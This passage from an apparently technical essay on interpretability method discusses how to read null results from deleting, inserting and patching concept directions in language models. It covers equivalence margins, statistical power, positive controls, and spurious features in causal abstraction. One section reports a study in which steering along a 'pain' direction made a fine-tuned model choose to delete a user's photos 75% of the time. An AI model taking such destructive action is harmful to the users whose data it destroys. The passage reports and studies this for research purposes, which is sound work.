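Quirke used positive controls to test whether the method could have detected a successful transfer. One was a function vector, a direction computed from worked examples of a task. Adding it to Qwen raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite.

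This difference resembles the toy network with three copies. An explicit instruction remains available at the prompt's own tokens and to other heads, so it may outweigh a single inserted state. The transfers could therefore have failed because the requested operation is encoded redundantly or because the heads never carried it.

Quirke trained a tiny transformer on addition and subtraction to test insertion when it has to override an instruction. Only one of three training runs produced a strong, compact state for the operation in the residual stream. In that run, adding the direction between the two operations raised the rate of successful overrides from 4% to 94%. The most effective random direction of the same size reached 33%. So the method can detect such a state, but this control covers one small network and doesn't test attention heads.

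Quirke also tried to switch the inner operation in problems such as (a + b) × c, by adding a direction to Qwen's residual stream. Before counting a null result, Quirke required the experiment to pass several validity gates:

1. The model solved enough of the problems without any edit.
2. Rewriting the prompt itself changed the answer as expected.
3. At some strength, the edit left answers intact when it matched the operation already requested.
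4. The same strength measurably changed the output.

The experiment passed, and the model never gave the other operation's answer in 32 attempts in each direction. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 10.9%, well under the 30% reference rate Quirke chose in advance. In one direction, however, the edit barely affected the output, so that null result is weaker. A similar attempt on Llama failed before Quirke could add the direction, and Quirke counts it as evidence for neither side.

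Quirke says these results don't show that a transferable state is absent. The state could be in MLPs, in other directions of the residual stream, or in several heads that have to change together. Quirke also has no positive control in which an insertion overrides an explicit instruction in a full-sized model. Without one, we can't tell whether the transfers failed because the state is missing or because the method is too weak to reveal it.

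### Removing one direction from a successful patch

When a patch has the intended effect, a researcher can remove part of it to test whether that part is needed. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, did this in Qwen3.6-27B with a task that separates an intermediate concept from the answer. Each prompt contains a table pairing four languages with letters, a short passage, and a question about which letter matches the passage's language.

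Suppose the passage is in Japanese, and the table pairs Japanese with K and Turkish with Z. Mazaheri copies the residual stream at the last few tokens into this prompt from another prompt that has a Turkish passage and a different table. If the patch carries the language, the model should look up Turkish in the first prompt's table and answer Z. If it carries only the finished answer, the model should give the letter that the other table pairs with Turkish. This avoids much of the ambiguity in the Mamba experiment, where the concept and the answer were the same.

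Patching at layer 39 of 64 made the model choose the predicted letter 30 to 40 percentage points more often than the average of the two other wrong letters, depending on how Mazaheri paired the prompts. Patches up to layer 33 didn't have this effect. A language inserted at layer 33 had disappeared from later layers, perhaps because those layers attended to the original passage again and recovered its language. Mazaheri favours this explanation but didn't test it. If it is right, the network can undo an insertion just as it can restore a deleted concept.

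An inserted concept that reaches later layers intact does not always affect the answer. Mazaheri compared patching the residual stream, the attention output and a single attention head, all at layer 39. The three patches' effects on how readable the new language was in later activations were within 12% of one another, but they shifted the model's preference for the predicted letter by 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35, respectively. A probe can confirm that an insertion reached later layers, but the size of its response doesn't measure how much the answer depends on the insertion.

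To find out what the successful patch relied on, Mazaheri removed the single direction associated with the new language's name, the same kind of word direction as in the experiments on looped transformers. This lowered the rate of predicted letters by 11 to 19 percentage points at layer 39 and by 8 to 15 points at layer 42.

The controls link this loss to the language. Removing a random direction, scaled to remove the same amount of the activation, changed the rate by at most 1.3 points. Removing directions for other languages changed it by at most 1.7 points on average. The language directions overlap, with an average cosine of 0.50, so Mazaheri also tried removing only the part of the correct direction that the other 19 didn't share. This lowered the rate by 13 to 21 points at layer 39.

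The loss was between 19% and 46% of the original rate in the three main sets of pairings, and 50% at layer 39 in a smaller run, so at least half of the effect survived. Mazaheri says the behaviour "runs through" the direction but does not claim that it accounts for the whole effect.

The surviving half shows that something else in the patch also influences the answer. The later layers couldn't have restored the new language from the passage, because the passage was still in the original language. Such restoration is hard to rule out in deletion experiments.

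This doesn't show that the patch held a second copy of the language. As with a probe's direction, removing the direction for the language's name could leave much of a single encoding in place. The patch may also have carried related information, such as the script or typical word endings. With only four languages in the table, that information might often be enough to pick the right one.

Refitting a probe on the patched activations would show whether the language was still readable after the removal. A stronger test would erase the language from the patch with LEACE, then measure the effect on the answer again. If the effect disappeared, a single linear encoding that the first removal only partly deleted could explain the result. If the effect persisted, the patch must contain either a nonlinear encoding of the language or other information from which later layers can compute it.

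## How much evidence does each claim need?

Deleting a direction, refitting a probe and patching an activation each give results with several possible explanations, so most claims about a concept need more than one kind of result. The table lists the results that would support each of five claims. Full erasure means removing all the information about the concept that a stated kind of probe can read at one place in the network. Joint removal means doing this in the same run at every place where that kind of probe can read the concept.

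| Claim | Probe | Refitted probe after full erasure | Behaviour after full erasure | Behaviour after joint removal | Behaviour after insertion | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not decodable here by this kind of probe | Chance here, but succeeds on a comparable network that should have the concept | – | – | – | – | Another kind of probe, set of labels, layer or position would work |
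| Absent from the network | Chance for every probe in a stated search, at all layers and positions | – | – | – | Swapping whole activations between inputs that differ only in the concept changes nothing | The network has the concept in a form outside the search |
| Present but unused for this task | Above chance | Chance | No change | No change | No change | Another task uses it, the task uses a form the probes can't read, or the effect is too small to detect |
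| Used and carried once | Above chance | Chance, there and in later layers | The expected errors | Little further loss | Answer follows the inserted value | The edit damaged something correlated with the concept |
| Used and carried redundantly | Above chance in several places | Chance where erased, above chance elsewhere | Little change, whichever place is erased | A loss greater than the sum of the separate losses | One copy is enough if the others are empty | The places carry different concepts that agree on these inputs |
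| None of these, because the deletion failed | Above chance | Above chance | No change | – | – | The concept is unused, used once or used redundantly |

A dash means the test isn't needed or can't be done. In the table, worse behaviour means that the edit did much more harm than matched control edits.

If erasing a concept at one place in a network produces the expected errors, no other copy was enough to keep the answer right. A researcher can therefore show that the network carries the concept once without searching for other copies. The concept may still be readable at several places that pass it along in a chain, but those places can't replace one another.

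It is harder to show that a network doesn't use a concept, because that takes several null results. The tests that produce them also tend to use the same eraser and the same measure of behaviour, so a single fault could explain all the null results.

### How small an effect could the study have missed?

A finite experiment can't show that an edit has exactly no effect. Suppose a researcher inserts a concept in 50 independent runs and the answer never changes. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

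(1 − p)^50 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.071

No successes in 50 trials is therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to 7.1%. The same formula gives the 10.9% limit for Quirke's 32 failed attempts. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 370 trials with no successes.

Whether 7.1% is low enough depends on the smallest effect that would matter, which the researcher should choose before looking at the results. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects at least that large. The usual version uses two one-sided tests. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the first tests whether the true effect could be +5 or more, and the second tests whether it could be −5 or less. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval fits between −5 and +5.

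For example, suppose erasing a concept lowers accuracy by 1 point. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the standard error.

| Standard error | 90% interval for the drop | Significantly different from zero? | Within 5 points of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −2.3 to 4.3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | −5.6 to 7.6 | No | No |

An ordinary significance test gives the same result for the last two rows, although only the middle one is evidence that the effect is small. In the top row, the effect is real but too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had this problem because with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect is statistically significant. It therefore reports the tightest margin that the data support. In the middle row, that margin would be 1 + 1.645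 × 2, or about 4.3 points. Readers can then decide whether an effect of that size would matter.

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With the usual 5% significance level, a study has 80% power to detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is its minimum detectable effect. If the standard error is 2 points, the minimum detectable effect is 5.6 points, so the study would often miss a true drop of 3 points. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends stating the minimum detectable effect in the same sentence as the null result. It also advises against running an experiment if no feasible sample would be large enough to detect the effect.

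These calculations can be too optimistic if the trials aren't independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an interval from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations for one effect and concludes that any true effect is smaller than 0.4. But the 195 measurements came from only 75 prompts, and the paper acknowledges that this weakens the conclusion. In the worst case, measurements from the same prompt are perfectly correlated, and the interval widens by a factor of √(195/75), or 1.6, and reaches −0.48, beyond the 0.4 margin.

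A measure can also be too coarse to register a change. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of claims about how models explain themselves, an edit left the measured text unchanged in 2,975 of 2,988 cases for Qwen3-8B. A deliberately large edit had confirmed that the intervention worked. But the model always chose its most probable token, so the edit could shift the probabilities without changing a word. The paper therefore does not treat an interval of exactly zero as evidence of equivalence. Measuring logits or probabilities avoids most of this problem.

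### Testing the test on a known case

Statistical power accounts only for random error. If the eraser is faulty or the task isn't sensitive to the concept, more trials will only make the wrong answer more precise. A positive control can detect such faults if the control works.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why that needs checking. Its ablation test measures whether removing a feature harms the prediction of a related word more than it harms other predictions. The positive control is to ablate the direction that most directly affects the word's logit, which should harm that word's prediction more than others.

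| Model and layer | Test detects the effect | Control has the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |

In the last row, the ablation usually harmed other predictions more than the one it targeted, so the 7% detection rate doesn't measure the test's sensitivity. The paper therefore uses the control only for the two Pythia-160M layers. At layer 4, the test misses about a fifth of the effects, even though the control directions were chosen for their influence on the word. It may well miss a larger share of the effects of ordinary features.

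A researcher can get a control with a known answer by planting a concept in the network on purpose. One could flip a coin for each prompt and add the result to the residual stream at a chosen layer, as +v for heads and −v for tails, where v is a fixed direction. Training the later layers in three different ways would then produce three test cases:

- **Used and carried once:** train the network to report the coin when asked.
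- **Used and carried redundantly:** add the coin at two token positions and train the network to report it, leaving out one of the two at random in many of the training examples so that it learns to work from either.
- **Present but unused:** add the coin but train the network on a task where it doesn't help.

The researcher controls the coin, so reversing it shows directly whether each network uses it. Someone who doesn't know which network is which can then run the full set of tests and try to sort the networks. Repeating this with a smaller and smaller v would show how weak a concept the tests can detect.

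With only 20 controls, even if the tests detect the planted concept every time, the true detection rate could be as low as 83% at two-sided 95% confidence. A planted coin is also easier to detect than most natural concepts, because it starts out along one clean direction and the network can't recompute it from the text. Failing this control would therefore discredit a null result, but passing it doesn't establish that the tests would detect a natural concept.

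### Removing a "pain" direction

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) report a null result that these standards can help to interpret. They studied 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they took the difference between the average activations for sentences describing pain and for control sentences. The controls were about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless sensations and neutral facts. They did this for two sets of sentences, one templated (S1) and one more natural (S2).

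Adding the S2 direction made all 25 models express distress in response to neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. The paper doesn't claim that the models consciously feel pain.

The ablation test used 100 conversations in which the user manipulates, insults, rejects or accuses the model. The main method edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no layer could write along the pain direction. Another version removed a wider subspace built from the pain directions of several layers. In 24 of the 25 models, the replies were essentially unchanged.

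| Check | What the ablation appendix reports |
|---|---|
| Is the direction gone? | Yes, at every layer for single directions, and nearly so for the subspace |
| Random controls | A random direction, and a random subspace of the same rank |
| Other concepts | Separate removal of directions for fear and negative emotion |
| Joint removal | S1 with S2, alone or together with fear or negative emotion |
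| Refitted probe | None |
| Positive control | None |
| Equivalence margin or power | None |

In some versions of the experiment, an edit meant to remove the direction during the run reduced the activation along it by only about 40%. The authors rightly gave those results less weight, since the check showed that the edit had only partly worked.

But removing the direction completely doesn't establish that the concept is gone, especially given how they constructed the direction. They took the difference between the averages and removed the part, p, that lay along the main directions of variation in the control sentences, leaving r. The ablation deletes only r, so at the layer where they computed the direction, the averages would still differ by p. Belrose and colleagues' theorem implies that a linear probe can still distinguish pain from the controls unless p is zero. The appendix describes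 the subspace removal as similar to LEACE, but the removal uses the same trimmed directions, so it doesn't have LEACE's guarantee. Refitting a probe after the removal would have shown how much remained.

Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation. The models mostly agreed with the user or said that AI has no human feelings, so there was little pain-related behaviour for the ablation to remove. A better test would use the pain sentences they had already given the models, each ending in "I feel:", which the models completed with suitable words. The probability of "pain" in those completions is a graded measure that starts well above zero. If it had stayed the same after the ablation, the null result would be much more informative.

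The paper concludes only that removing the directions "does not change this specific baseline". This wording rightly avoids implying that the models lack a representation of pain or never use one. But it is still a claim of equivalence, and the appendix gives neither a similarity score for the replies nor an estimate of how large a change the comparison could have missed.

The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, the smallest instruction-tuned model tested. Without the pain directions, it sometimes responded to hostility as if it were a joke. For example, it replied "That's a good one!" to "You think nothing. You feel nothing."

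| Direction removed | Replies that treat hostility as humour, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Random, fear or negative emotion (each separately) | 0 |
| S1 | 6 |
| S2 | 17 |
| S1 and S2 | 26 |

Counts of 17 and 26 are very unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for the 25 models in which such a change could have appeared. But the authors seem to have noticed this behaviour after the fact, so it needs to be tested on a fresh set of conversations. One random direction is a weak control if it accounts for much less variance than S2. The joint count of 26 is close to 6 + 17 = 23, so there is no sign that either direction acts as a backup for the other.

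The exception suggests that the direction can matter when a model has a behaviour that ablation could disrupt. This model engaged earnestly with hostile users before the ablation. Models that gave stock denials might have lost the same information without their replies visibly changing.

Successful steering doesn't settle whether the models ordinarily use the direction either. At the layer where the authors extracted the direction, it was only about 10% as long as the residual stream, so they added it at an earlier layer, where it was about 60% as long, which is a large change to the activations. In another experiment, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B model chose between a button that deletes a user's photos and a switch that does nothing. Steering made it choose the button 75% of the time. When hostile conversations activated the direction without steering, it chose the button in none of 560 trials.

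If the 560 trials were independent, they would put the true rate below 0.7%. But they came from 140 conversations, and counting each conversation once raises the upper limit to 2.6%. Either way, the natural activation affected this extreme choice far less than the steering did.

The ablation is therefore not enough evidence that the model doesn't use the concept of pain. These replies may not depend on the concept, the edit may have missed another form of it, or the model may use it in ways that don't show in the text.

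### Can more searching always overturn a null result?

Some researchers would treat every claim of absence as provisional, because a wider search might find the concept. Past results support this caution. Linear probes couldn't recover the Othello board until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels, and Tucker and colleagues found effects of syntax in a model where earlier work had found none.

Others point out that a search can be so wide that it finds everything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a version of this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher trains a reversible map that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces their values with those from another input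 and uses the map to convert the result back into an activation. The test succeeds if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Their theorem says that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves the task passes this test on every network that solves it. It makes three further assumptions of substance: different inputs produce different activations, every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, and the network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's variables. (There is also a technical condition on the set of inputs.)

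Since the activation identifies the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer itself and then produce an activation that makes the network output it. The map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. An unlimited map can therefore make almost any concept appear to control the output, just as an unlimited probe can find almost any concept in the activations.

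The problem also arose in practice when Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia models on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm whose one internal variable is the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, and also worked on the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start of training. The success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance.

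These results undermine the idea that every null result is provisional. A search that succeeds on a random network would have succeeded whether or not the trained network had the concept, so its success is no reason to reject a claim of absence. Only a search that could have failed can overturn a null result. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable. The claim that a network has a concept in some form is not falsifiable if the search for it is unlimited.

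### Why a linear limit isn't enough

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that allowing only linear maps does not rule out spurious features. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the planted concept is present but unused. A linear map can combine this neuron with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate between "the man" and "the woman" then changes the verb's number, as if the model used gender to choose it.

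This resembles the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, except that the direction affecting the output can be one the model normally uses for something else. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output.

They found such a map in Pythia-1B for the rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, which no competent model of English should follow. They also found one in Llama-3.1-8B for a more plausible concept, whether a two-digit addition requires carrying a one. Changing this feature changed the tens digit as expected. But removing the two-dimensional subspace that contained it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Accuracy after removing random subspaces averaged 99.12%.

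Redundancy would also produce a successful insertion and a harmless removal, and the authors acknowledge that other components may have compensated. Two further results make a spurious feature more likely. First, the same kind of map could use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which are unrelated to carrying. Second, when the authors moved activations around the two-dimensional subspace, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. By contrast, for ordinary subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. Mapping the outputs in this way is a useful addition to any insertion test.

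### Where to stop

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations between system and algorithm, which limits the search for a translation. They argue that we should choose this class based on what we want the explanation to do, especially for generalisation and prediction.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit that decides whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched. Let b₁ be +1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and define b₂ the same way for the second pair. The correct answer is then b₁b₂. Suppose the circuit stores b₁ and b₁b₂, then outputs the stored b₁b₂. It never stores b₂, but we can recover b₂ by multiplying the two stored numbers. The circuit implements an algorithm that compares b₁ with b₂ if we permit that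 translation, but not if we permit only linear ones. They question whether we would want to say that it implements this algorithm, and the stricter answer seems better here because the output is just a copy of a stored number.

However, always requiring linear translations would be too strict, because networks can compute nonlinear functions of their activations. The Othello case suggests widening the search only as long as it does much better on the trained network than on networks that should lack the concept. Probes with a hidden layer met this condition on the Othello network, so their success was informative, unlike that of the most flexible maps in the indirect-object task, which didn't meet it.

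Testing a map on new inputs is another check. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on another, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names instead of finding a general variable. A map that fails this way shouldn't count as evidence against a claim that the concept is absent.

A claim of absence should state the kinds of probe or map used, the layers and positions searched, the labels, and the smallest effect the search could detect. It should also report results on control networks and new inputs. To overturn the claim, someone would have to find the concept with a search that passes the same checks.

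Applying this rule takes judgment, because even simple probes can read some concepts from a network with random weights. The researcher then has to decide whether the gap between the trained and random networks is large enough. A trained network might also use a concept in a form so complicated that any search able to find it would also succeed on random networks. The rule can't exclude that possibility, so the claim of absence has to be limited to the forms that the search could meaningfully test.
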